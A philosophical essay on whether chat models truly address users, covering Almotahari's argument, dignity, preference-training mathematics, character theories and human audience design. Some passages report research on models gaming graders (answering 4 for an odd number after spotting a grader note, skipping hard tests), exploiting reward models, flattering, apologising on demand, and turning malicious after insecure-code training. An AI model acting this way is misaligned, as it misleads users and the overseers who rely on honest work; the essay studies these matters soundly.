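Almotahari reserves "assertion" for statements in which the speaker gives their word. When all goes well, the listener gains knowledge through a joint inquiry. Liars can assert too, because they have the ability to cooperate and exploit it. People also learn in other ways, such as by looking at a clock, and Almotahari suggests that they learn from models in one of these other ways, perhaps as macaques learn from one another's calls.

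The argument depends mostly on step 2. Almotahari defends it indirectly, by appealing to fairness. He does not rely on how models process a request, because he thinks words such as "deliberate" are too elastic. People even say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Cooperation benefits both sides, so a partner who receives discursive respect and does not return it is freeloading. If a model had such respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But someone who walks away from a person mid-sentence owes that person an explanation or an apology, whereas a user who closes the browser tab while a model is replying owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the model had no discursive respect for the user in the first place.

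### What the closed tab shows

This reasoning infers a model's attitude from what users owe it, but users might owe it nothing for other reasons. Discursive respect means giving due weight to the partner's conversational goal. If a model has such a goal, it is presumably that the user gets what they came for, and closing the tab after reading enough doesn't frustrate that goal. The user can also come back a week later and continue from the stored record.

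Almotahari notes that freeloading can be unfair even when it frustrates nobody's goals, since societies can shape people to accept unfair treatment. That is true, but it complicates his own example. Developers have shaped models to serve without complaint, so if a model did have discursive respect, closing the tab might be unfair to it even though nothing seemed wrong.

Some people also dispute the intuition about the tab. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) analyses a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. Roose ignored its questions about him and kept pressing it after it asked to change the subject. Some critics accused him of failing to show it ethical consideration. However, the columnist quoted in the paper argued that people must treat AI with empathy if it is to learn empathy, which is a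 reason to be kind to a chatbot but does not imply that people owe it kindness as a conversational partner. Almotahari explains the urge to be polite to chatbots as a spillover from make-believe, like the discomfort players feel when they have to hurt a virtual dog. The episode therefore does little to undermine his intuition, though what he infers from that intuition is weaker.

Almotahari himself allows exceptions. An adult can have discursive respect for a very young child or a pet without being entitled to it in return, because the adult is a caretaker and does most of the work of communicating. Perhaps a model could likewise respect its users without their owing it respect. The parallel is imperfect, since toddlers are excused because they can't reciprocate, and users can. Still, the exception shows that respect creates an obligation to reciprocate only under further conditions, and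 Almotahari's argument requires those conditions to hold between users and models.

Almotahari limits the exception by saying that talk with toddlers and pets is not conversation in Grice's full sense. One sign of this is that nobody expects a toddler's words to carry the usual hints and implications. People do expect them from chat models. If the poet asks whether the poem is ready to submit and the model answers that the title is excellent, the poet will gather that the poem isn't ready. Judged by this sign, the poet and the model are having the kind of conversation in which respect matters.

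Almotahari holds that users owe models nothing, and suggests as one possible explanation that disrespect cannot harm models. A person whose conversation partner walks off may feel small or come to doubt a self-image they value, but he thinks it plausible that present models cannot suffer this. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems can be better or worse off at all. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) share his low estimate of current chatbots, but acknowledge in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that others think some AI systems may already have moral status.

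The argument has a problem whether or not disrespect can harm a model. If it can, closing the tab may wrong the model, and the intuition is mistaken. If it can't, that alone explains why users owe the model nothing, and the closed tab is not evidence of whether the model gives their goals proper weight.

Almotahari could reply that respect includes the power to put others under an obligation, so nothing invulnerable to disrespect can respect anyone. But his definition does not require that power. He adapts it from an early article in which Darwall mentions a boxer's respect for an opponent's left hook, and a left hook has no claims on anyone. Darwall later criticised that account because a person could satisfy it without relating to anyone else, and Almotahari invites readers who agree with the criticism to amend the definition. The amendment, however, makes step 1 much harder to accept.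 An adviser whom no insult can affect might still answer every question with care. If cooperative speech required vulnerability to disrespect, this adviser could not cooperate or assert anything, which is hard to believe.

A defender of models might claim only that they have "quasi-respect", a state that functions as discursive respect does but lacks its human associations. Almotahari answers that any state with that function would help conversations succeed, and would therefore create the same debt. Since users owe models no such debt, he concludes that models lack quasi-respect too. But helping a joint activity along may create a debt only when the helper can be treated unfairly. In that case, a model could reliably adjust its answers to what the poet needs to know, and the poet would still owe it nothing. The model might aim at the poet's understanding without giving its word. Almotahari's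 conclusion about assertion, in his narrow sense, could then be correct even though his argument does not show that models are indifferent to whether their users understand.

A more direct test would check whether a model's replies follow its user's goals. Almotahari mentions that models often produce falsehoods, and quotes the explanation that their training rewards plausible text regardless of its truth. That explanation fits base models better than chat models, since developers now also reward correct answers. Kwon's experiment comes closer to testing for discursive respect. The three models that registered what a user wanted but did not act on it by default failed to give the user's goal its proper weight, so the disposition seems to vary between models.

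Almotahari also uses step 2 to question whether models know what sentences mean. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, he compares truth with winning at chess. Understanding what winning is requires knowing that players choose their moves in order to win, and understanding truth similarly requires knowing how it should govern assertion. He argues that a speaker incapable of discursive respect lacks this knowledge. Yet he also says that bullshitters, who do not care whether they get things right for their listeners, understand the importance of truth perfectly well. He would have to explain why understanding truth requires a capacity for respect even if, like the bullshitter, the speaker never uses it.

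### The user's own dignity

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen start from the same tradition but worry about the dignity of the chatbot's user. On their account, dignity is the standing a moral agent has among other moral agents, who can all make demands of one another. People can offend against other people's dignity and also against their own, for instance by sacrificing a career to a partner's elaborate household demands.

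1. To treat something as a moral agent is to acknowledge that it has the authority to make claims on one.
2. Acknowledging this authority is a kind of submission unless the other party can acknowledge one's own authority in return.
3. Current chatbots cannot do so, because they lack moral and rational attitudes.
4. So people who treat chatbots as moral agents debase themselves.

They illustrate the second premise with the legend that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul and have the senators heed its opinions. The senators would have had to treat the horse as a colleague even though it could never reciprocate.

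Van der Rijt and colleagues see no harm in asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo, which is like pressing a button on a cash machine. Asking it to pick reliable sources on the Middle East is more doubtful, because that takes judgement. Taking its advice on a family quarrel is worse, and companion chatbots are the worst, because they are meant to be treated as friends or partners. Their worry clearly covers the poet, who asks for an opinion and may act on it.

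Darwall's own theory offers the best reply. Metapsychology's review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* explains that advice is not second-personal, because it affects what people believe they have reason to do and makes no direct claim on their will. Orders do make such a claim. In an example from Darwall's book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a private who ignores a sergeant's order to do push-ups wrongs the sergeant. A poet wrongs nobody by ignoring a critic's advice, so the poet can weigh the model's suggestions and keep the last stanza without granting the model authority, a freedom Caligula's senators would not have had.

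Van der Rijt and colleagues could answer that asking for advice already treats the adviser as capable of judgement, and as open to thanks or blame for the result. A user who credits a model with judgement it lacks is mistaken about the model. The mistake may be harmful, but it does not rank the user below the model.

Complaints to a chatbot are harder to defend, because a complaint makes a claim on whoever receives it. A passenger who complains about a ruined journey wants the railway company to acknowledge the wrong as well as pay a refund, and the acknowledgement has value only if it is sincere. A chatbot can write the apology, but if van der Rijt and colleagues are right about current chatbots, nobody means it. The company slights the passenger by deciding that no person will hear the complaint, and the passenger's manners towards the chatbot have little to do with it.

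### What answerability would look like in conduct

A person who avoids stepping on other people's feet but answers to nobody behaves like everyone else until someone complains. Finding out whether a model is answerable therefore requires seeing what it does after someone challenges it.

Suppose the poet objects that the last stanza does not repeat the first, because the speaker of the poem has changed by then. An answerable critic would look again and either withdraw the criticism or explain why it still holds. Van der Rijt and colleagues point out that sincerely justifying a refusal can be as respectful as complying. Giving way at once can be less respectful. A model that drops its criticism because the poet sounds hurt treats the hurt as a bad state to relieve, without considering whether the poet is right.

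*Dialog-IA*, an article that applies Bakhtin's theory to ChatGPT, reports a small test in which ChatGPT received repeated, rude orders to apologise without being told what for. It apologised every time. At first it also asked what had happened, but at the fourth command it wrote only "I apologize." It also apologised for its existence when told to. An apology accepts responsibility for something in particular, so apologising on demand for nothing is only obedience. The early replies were better because they included a question about what the complaint was. The test consisted of a few prompts to one chatbot, so it provides little evidence of how other models would respond.

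Commitments take longer to observe. A model might agree at the start to point out every cliché in a poet's work, and keep that commitment in the ninth draft even though the poet has grown fond of one and may disapprove. It can keep the commitment only while the conversation record or a saved note still contains the agreement.

A chat model can produce a justification for almost anything when asked, so the test of a stated reason is whether it affects the model's other judgments. Suppose the model says that a poem's ending is weak because it explains what the first stanza has already shown. The model should drop the objection if the poet removes the explanation, and raise it against another poem with the same fault. If it does neither, the stated reason probably had no part in its verdict.

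A model could pass all these tests and still not meet Schlangen's condition that a speaker must be able to face consequences. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model after complaints, but this is a consequence for the model only if the model has something to lose. If the poet sends out a bad poem on the model's advice, the company that offered the model to the public is the one with something to lose.

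## What "only predicting" and "optimising for approval" can mean

People who deny that chat models address anyone often say that a model is only predicting text, or only optimising for approval. Both descriptions partly fit current chat models, because developers first train a network to predict text and then adjust it according to what graders prefer. But each description can mean several things, most of which could be true of a model that does address people.

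### Four claims about approval

To say that a model optimises for approval may mean that:

1. training made its way of replying more likely because graders approved of such replies;
2. its replies tend to be ones that graders approve of;
3. it works out what a grader will approve of and replies accordingly;
4. it wants approval.

Suppose the model replies warmly to the poet. Its training may have favoured warmth, and graders might like the reply, but these are facts about the model's past and about the graders. Both could be true whatever happened inside the network as it wrote the reply.

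A model can also win approval without aiming at it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. This habit earns reward even if the model has no idea what its grader looks for. They also observed a model that did take its grader into account. When asked for a random odd number, it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

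Even that answer does not show that the model wanted approval. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might seek approval only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. And a model that did want approval could still address the user, just as Grice's examinee wants marks and still means the answer. To rule that out, the approval account would have to include the claim that the grader's judgment, not the user's understanding, guides the model.

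### The coin at the end of the level

Selection by a reward does not imply wanting that reward, as one experiment shows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right in every training level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still played competently, but it had learned to run right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

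*CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, shows how easily success can be mistaken for desire. Its trained player got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that picked at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained player's skill at staying alive. Likewise, a model's replies might usually please graders without the model having their approval as a goal.

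During preference training, the replies that graders like may mostly be the same ones that inform the user and sound warm. If so, the reward cannot determine whether the network learns to pursue approval, informing the user or warmth. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn whichever goal is easiest to learn. In one of their experiments, they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, the network went to the gem 89% of the time, though the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

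Another of their mazes is more favourable to the address account. The network earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it still collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to pursue a means to the reward for its own sake. A model trained on raters' approval could similarly come to pursue the user's understanding, because informing people often earns a good rating, but it could just as easily come to pursue praise.

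The game-playing network was trained only on the game and could not have represented its own training. A chat model's training data includes a lot of text about how developers train and grade chat models, so it could acquire a desire for approval in ways that the smaller network could not. The coin experiment therefore shows that the training doesn't necessarily produce such a desire, but not that the desire is unlikely.

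More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that the network went for the coin far more often when 2% of training levels placed it randomly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the network could find the coin anywhere after training in which its position varied only within the last fifth of the level. The equivalent for a chat model would be training on cases where informing the user conflicts with pleasing them, such as when a hopeful poet shares a weak poem, with graders who can recognise the weakness.

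### The formula behind preference training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard mathematics of preference training in three steps, which make the role of graders explicit. Let x be the conversation so far, y a reply and r(x,y) the reward for that reply.

Developers first fit the reward model to raters' choices between pairs of replies, on the assumption that a reply's chance of winning depends on the two rewards:

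P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If one reply's reward is 1 higher than another's, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to the same message would not change them. A high reward means that raters would choose the reply over the alternatives, which might all be bad.

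Next, developers train the chat model, π, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the model after training on example dialogues. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the new model's replies. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

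The model that does best by this measure is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the quantity as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the part with Z(x), and the divergence from π* is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives the poet a frank reply with probability 0.5, a qualified one with probability 0.3 and a flattering one with probability 0.2, and that β is 0.5. Raters who like praise produce rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for these replies. The formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each result by their total, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. Raters who like frankness produce rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 instead.

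| Reply | Before training | Reward if raters like praise | Result | Reward if raters like frankness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Qualified | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Flattering | 0.20 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.04 |

The same procedure, starting from the same model, produces a flatterer in one case and a frank critic in the other. The reply the poet gets therefore depends on the raters' standards as well as on training for approval. If the two kinds of rater were equally common, each reply would win half its comparisons and earn the same reward, so training would not change the probability of either.

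The outcome also depends on β. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a large β keeps the model close to the reference model, while a β close to zero puts all the probability on the highest-scoring replies that the reference model could have written. With raters who like praise, the probability of flattery is 0.23 when β is 5, 0.53 when it is 0.5, and 0.99 when it is 0.1.

The formula doesn't mention wanting anything, or even working anything out. A weighted die that came up "flattering" 53% of the time would satisfy it exactly. Rafailov and colleagues also show that one can run the formula backwards and treat β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as a reward. Almost any change in a model's replies is therefore optimal for some reward, so describing a model this way reveals little about what goes on inside it. Cognitive scientists use a formula of much the same form to model human speakers.

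One training method uses no separate grader. It takes stored pairs of replies and directly makes the one raters preferred more probable and the other less probable. Raters' approval still shapes how the model replies, but the model doesn't write replies to be scored during this training.

### Whose approval

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards from human preferences and to rewards for correct answers. Only the source of r changes, but this makes a great difference for the poet.

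If the approver is the user, a poet who hoped for praise may reward the model for giving it. Paid raters have no poem at stake, but they often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, and note that such projects often recruited raters from only one or two parts of the world. A reward model imitates these raters imperfectly, and a chat model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, for example by writing replies that score well but that no rater would like.

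Developers can also have another model judge replies against a written specification, such as a general constitution or a scoring guide for one particular request. A guide for the poem might award points for identifying the forced rhymes and the redundant last stanza, so flattery would score badly if the judging model applied the guide properly. Finally, developers can use a program to check a sum or run software tests. Flattery does not affect the result of such a check, but a program of this kind cannot check a verdict on a poem.

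Developers now combine several training methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three: training on example dialogues, preference training, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. According to Lambert, preference training mainly affects style and qualities that are hard to measure, while training on verifiable answers improves performance in areas such as mathematics and code.

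The companies' own documents are consistent with this. OpenAI's account of its sycophancy problem shows that it scores replies on far more than whether users like them. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic write that training reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discourages inaccurate or harmful ones. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of a model from a training run devoted to capabilities, before any safety training. Different parts of one model's training can therefore reward quite different things.

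"Approval" can mean different things even for one model. When a program checks the answers, optimising for approval mostly means optimising for correct answers. To optimise for approval itself, a model would need a general idea of a grader that covered a paid rater, a constitution and a set of software tests. Tests by Højmark and colleagues suggest that some models act on such an idea, but training with rewards does not require one.

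### What "only predicting" leaves out

A base model's probabilities are predictions in the ordinary sense, because they estimate how existing text continues. Preference training changes this, so the 0.53 in the poem example does not estimate how often people flatter poets.

Korbak and colleagues show that such figures can still be treated as predictions. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which is used to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The reference model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward acts as the evidence. On this reading, preference training turns a predictor of text into a predictor of text that meets the graders' standards. "Only predicting" and "optimising for approval" can therefore describe the same probabilities, so neither phrase can explain why a model does or doesn't address anyone.

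Marks and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which each reply that training reinforces is evidence about a character. Reinforcing a reply makes the network more likely to portray the kind of character who would write it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests went on to express a desire to harm people, as a malicious programmer might. It would also explain why the wider malice did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, since an obliging assistant would also have complied. Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of the idea, in which training does nothing else, goes further than the evidence.

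If the idea is even roughly right, raters who reward flattery make several characters more likely at once. One is a salesman who praises a poem because he wants a good review, and another is a doting grandparent who loves the poem and means the praise. Whether approval training creates a character who wants approval would then depend on which character best fits the full range of replies that raters reward.

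Predicting text can involve addressing someone, though the word "only" also suggests that it can't. Much of the text a network learns to predict is people addressing one another in letters, interviews and web forum answers, where what comes next depends on who asked and what that person has misunderstood. If the poet misreads the criticism of the ending, a network that predicts what a careful critic would write will predict a correction, and the poet will receive it.

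Predicting a speaker is still different from being one, just as a novelist who writes a swindler's letter is not a swindler. But the swindler's victim is also fictional, while the poet who reads the predicted critic's words is a real person.

### The character as the speaker

Marks and colleagues set out several views of how this character relates to the network. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. Supporters of this view picture the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system on which the character runs, and any goals belong to the character. The critic's kindness may be a performance if the network has its own goals. Otherwise, only the character could be the speaker.

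They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present. Suppose developers train a system to keep users engaged, and it learns to present whichever character holds each user's attention. The system as a whole then behaves as if something in it wanted attention, even if no character does. The poet might get sincere encouragement from a character who believes in the poem, while the system presents that character because poets stay longer with someone who believes in them. Similarly, a café that keeps only the waiters its customers like may still employ waiters who care about the customers. A character can therefore address the user even when the system selects that character for approval.

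The evidence on whether there is an agent behind the character a model plays is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem but continued the text as though the request were part of a data file, much as a base model would. The output showed no sign of an agent behind the character.

Another of their tests points the other way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message announcing a coin toss, in which heads meant a probability puzzle that the Assistant would like and tails meant a harmful request. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically stayed near 50% across many variants. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice, which is hard to explain if the network only portrays each speaker as accurately as it can. Marks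 and colleagues do not consider either result conclusive.

### Whether the character is anything real

When a department-store Father Christmas asks a child what she wants, the actor playing him is really asking, even though Father Christmas does not exist. A chat model may have no actor behind the character, so a defender of the character view has to explain who addresses the poet.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that nobody addresses the user, except in a game of make-believe. Mallory distinguishes a character from the prop that generates it. A doll is a prop that lets children imagine a baby, whatever its manufacturer intended. The ELIZA program was also a prop, and the character that users talked to was a therapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Mallory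 replies that if she had believed it was a new form of intelligent life, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and that she didn't want a colleague watching.

People can learn from such games. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot in order to explain where a real town is. A calculator's "answers" are useful even though it doesn't understand numbers. The poet could learn something true about the last stanza by imagining that a critic had pointed it out.

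Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, extend this kind of account to what users imagine an artificial companion is doing while they are away. Mallory accepts that some people really believe they are talking to a person, and intends the theory only for the chatbots of the time.

The theory assumes that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* defends this claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject it. The theory also presents users as either pretending or mistaken, but a user might believe, perhaps correctly, that they are dealing with something real that is not a person.

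Chalmers proposes that this something is a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation. It is unlikely to be the network itself, which serves many people at once, or a particular computer, since the next message may go to another one. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains that a thread is a series of runs of the model, each of which receives the conversation record from the one before. Chalmers compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which several computers in different places may maintain but which is real enough for customers to put things in it and find them there later.

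The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. One step of a conversation may run in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only a transcript in common. Birch imagines a doctor who promises patients the same doctor at every visit because each successor will read full notes, a promise no patient would accept. But the successors in Birch's example have different brains and pasts. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects that a fair comparison would give the new doctor the old one's exact brain state and experience, in which case it is far less obvious that the new doctor would be somebody else.

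That reply works only while the same network handles every step. Keeling and Street acknowledge in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that products may send some messages to a smaller or larger model. They therefore locate the character in the exchange between user and software, so it can survive a change of network as long as its beliefs and dispositions carry over. They argue that the character has a mind by Dennett's standard, though not necessarily a conscious one, because ascribing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to predict what it will do.

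Keeling and Street first test this standard on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen. Her fellow player can predict the Queen's next move from the Queen's desire for order at court. He can predict it equally well from what Roberta wants and believes, and this also works when someone steps out of the game, so there is no need to attribute a separate mind to the Queen. With a chat model, Keeling and Street find no mind behind the character that could play Roberta's role.

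The user does not invent the character either. If two users disagree about whether a chat model will refuse a request, they can ask it and find out. By contrast, Chuck, the castaway in the film *Cast Away*, invents a personality for Wilson, a volleyball. Two castaways who separately predicted Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, because nothing about the ball could show either of them to be wrong.

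Unlike Wilson's behaviour, the character's does not depend on the user's imagination, but neither does a television detective's. Two viewers can predict what the detective will do and check their predictions against the next episode, yet the detective has no mind, because the writers' minds explain everything the detective does. The case for the character's mind therefore depends on the network not playing the writer's role, and the coin-toss result makes it harder to be sure that the network has no preferences of its own. The case also depends on Dennett's standard, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument.

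If the character is what addresses the poet, something real is at least fitting the reply to the poet, because a different message would produce a different reply. Fiction does not usually work like this, since readers cannot get replies from a character such as Sherlock Holmes. Whether anything real also aims at the poet's understanding depends on whether the character's aims help to explain the reply, as they would if it kept correcting the poet until the poet understood. A conversation thread that did this would plausibly count as a speaker on any theory that identifies aims by their role in behaviour. But it would be hard to hold the thread answerable for its advice, because a poet who opens a new chat to complain reaches a different thread, which never gave the advice and may have no record of it.

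## Human speakers also anticipate and adjust to their listeners

A friend who reads the poem will guess how the poet is going to take each remark, and would probably like to stay friends. Nobody concludes from this that the friend isn't really talking to the poet. Defenders of the address account make the same point about chat models when critics say that a model only predicts what will please. Spelled out, their reply runs:

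1. Human speakers predict how their listeners will react and choose their words accordingly.
2. They often do so in order to be liked.
3. They still address the people they talk to.
4. So predicting reactions and seeking approval do not rule out address.

### How speakers fit their words to a listener

Radio newsreaders make a good test of the first premise, because they may read the same news to different audiences. In *Language style as audience design* (1984), Bell studied four newsreaders at New Zealand's public broadcaster. Each worked for two stations, YA and ZB, and YA's listeners had higher social status. All four voiced a t between two vowels more often on ZB, so that "better" sounded more like "bedder". They used the same studios and read the same kind of text on both stations, so the difference presumably came from the audience.

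The newsreaders could not hear their listeners, so they must have relied on some idea of them. On YA they moved away from how their listeners spoke and towards the prestige accent of British broadcasting, because those listeners thought a competent newsreader should sound like that. Bell's later chapter *Leaving Home* describes the same tendency across the country's stations, though some community stations kept local features and music stations for young people used a variant that seemed American. Bell called such adjustment audience design, a term researchers now use for any shaping of an utterance to fit what its listener knows, needs or expects.

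Speakers can adjust to how they expect a listener to talk, even when that expectation is wrong. Bell describes an experiment in which Thai speakers talked to two people who both spoke standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. The speakers used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the ethnically Chinese person, although that person did not talk that way.

Conversation gives speakers a way to correct such mistakes. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) tested eight pairs of students, with a screen between the partners. Both partners had pictures of the same 12 abstract shapes. One partner, the director, had to get the other to put the shapes in a particular order, and each pair did this six times. One director first described a shape as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round called it "the ice skater".

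On average, directors used 41 words per shape in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per shape fell from 3.7 to about one. Their partners asked for more description in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The pairs made few mistakes throughout. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that both partners take responsibility for understanding and try to establish that the listener has understood well enough for their purposes before they move on. They cite earlier research in which people shortened their descriptions less when talking into a tape recorder.

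Human speakers therefore use feedback as well as prediction. They can offer a phrase with a questioning tone, wait for a response and revise a sentence halfway through. A chat model can do something similar between messages, but it can't see the poet frown while it is writing a reply.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review many further experiments on how speakers adjust to particular partners. People describing postcards of New York used bare place names for someone they believed to be a New Yorker and fuller descriptions for someone else. In another experiment, speakers who knew two dialects alternated between partners from each, and chose words such as "apartment" or "flat" to suit the current listener. Wu and Cai propose that speakers choose words by weighing how well their partner will understand the message against the effort of producing it. Theirs is one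 of several mathematical models based on this idea.

### Adjusting in order to be liked

Making oneself clear is different from making oneself agreeable. Wu and Cai cite a comparison of how people talk to babies and to pets. Speakers used a higher, more affectionate voice with both, but pronounced their vowels more distinctly only with babies, who might learn to understand the words.

Speakers also adjust to adults in ways that do little to help them understand. Bell analyses the linguist Nikolas Coupland's recordings of a travel agency assistant. When she spoke to clients from occupational groups below her own, her pronunciation moved on average about 55% of the way from her usual level to theirs. With clients from higher groups, the shifts were small and inconsistent. The clients would presumably have understood her in any accent. Bell attributes the adjustment to her job, which was to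 win business, and suggests that moving slightly more than halfway may work best when a speaker is under strong pressure to win approval.

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to theatre, in which people perform for one another and try to control the impression they make. Audiences know this and look for signs that the performer can control less easily. In one of his examples, from the Shetland Islands, a crofter's wife smiled politely while a visitor praised her cooking, and watched how eagerly the visitor ate. She discounted the compliment because the visitor wanted to please her, but she had no doubt that the visitor was speaking to her.

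Speakers also adjust what they say about a subject to suit their listener's opinion of it. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) give the example of describing a new colleague more favourably to someone who likes that colleague. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) report a typical experiment in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*. They gave 65 students in Cologne an essay about a man called Michael, whose behaviour they could interpret kindly or unkindly, for instance as adventurous or reckless. Each student had to describe Michael without naming him, so that another student, Armin, could pick him out of a group. The experimenter mentioned in passing to some students that Armin liked Michael, and to others that he didn't.

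Two raters scored the descriptions from −5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The average was 1.00 when Armin supposedly liked Michael and −0.86 when he didn't. Later the researchers asked the students to recall the original essay as exactly as they could, and scored their recollections in the same way.

| What the student heard about Armin's attempt | Recall if Armin liked Michael | Recall if Armin disliked Michael |
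|---|---|---|
| He identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| He failed to identify Michael | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Students who heard that their message had worked remembered Michael much as they had described him. Those who heard that it had failed showed no reliable shift in memory, although they had slanted their descriptions too. Psychologists call the shift the "saying-is-believing" effect. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports it in China, both online and face to face. According to Wagner and Echterhoff, such influences on memory can arise without anyone intending or noticing them.

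A wish to be liked explains only some of this. In *Relational Motives Driving Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, people slanted their descriptions only for a listener they had found desirable to talk to, which fits the second premise well. But Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll found that speakers' memories shifted when the listener belonged to their own group and not when the listener was an outsider, and that trust in the listener's judgement explained the difference. The students had read an ambiguous essay about Michael, a stranger whom Armin supposedly knew, so moving towards Armin's view was partly a reasonable way to find out what Michael was like. Similarly, someone who softens a criticism after hearing the poet's view may be giving in, or may be learning from a person who knows the poem better.

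### How much people overlook

People often fail to allow for what their listener knows. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had 61 people in Ireland name objects on a grid for a partner, who was in fact a recorded computer voice. Participants could see which squares were hidden from the partner. When there were two objects of a kind, they always had to name the smaller one. If both could see a large ring and a small one, "the small ring" was a sensible description. If only the participant could see the large ring, "the ring" would have been enough, and "small" might have puzzled the partner.

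Participants added "small" nearly as often in the second situation as in the first, but hardly ever when there was no larger ring. The partner's view influenced them somewhat, but their own view influenced them much more. Talking to a machine may have made them less considerate, though Jacka and colleagues point out that people also talk in this self-centred way to other people.

Listeners make the corresponding mistake. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, cite experiments by Boaz Keysar and colleagues in which listeners assumed that a speaker meant whichever object they themselves had in mind. This assumption is often correct, so people can rely on it in most conversations. People also tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, and their listeners may not correct them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who admits to being lost risks looking foolish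 or offending the speaker, and so may pretend to understand. Speakers can therefore think they have adjusted to a listener far better than they have.

Researchers disagree about how early, if at all, knowledge of a partner affects speaking and understanding. Wu and Cai describe an influential theory by Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, in which partners come to use the same words largely because hearing a word makes it easier to produce. In this theory, thinking about the partner's mind is optional and takes extra effort, and people do it mostly when the automatic process fails. However, people reuse a computer's words more when a start-up screen presents it as basic rather than advanced, even if it behaves identically in both cases. Recent exposure to a word cannot explain that difference, since the exposure is the same.

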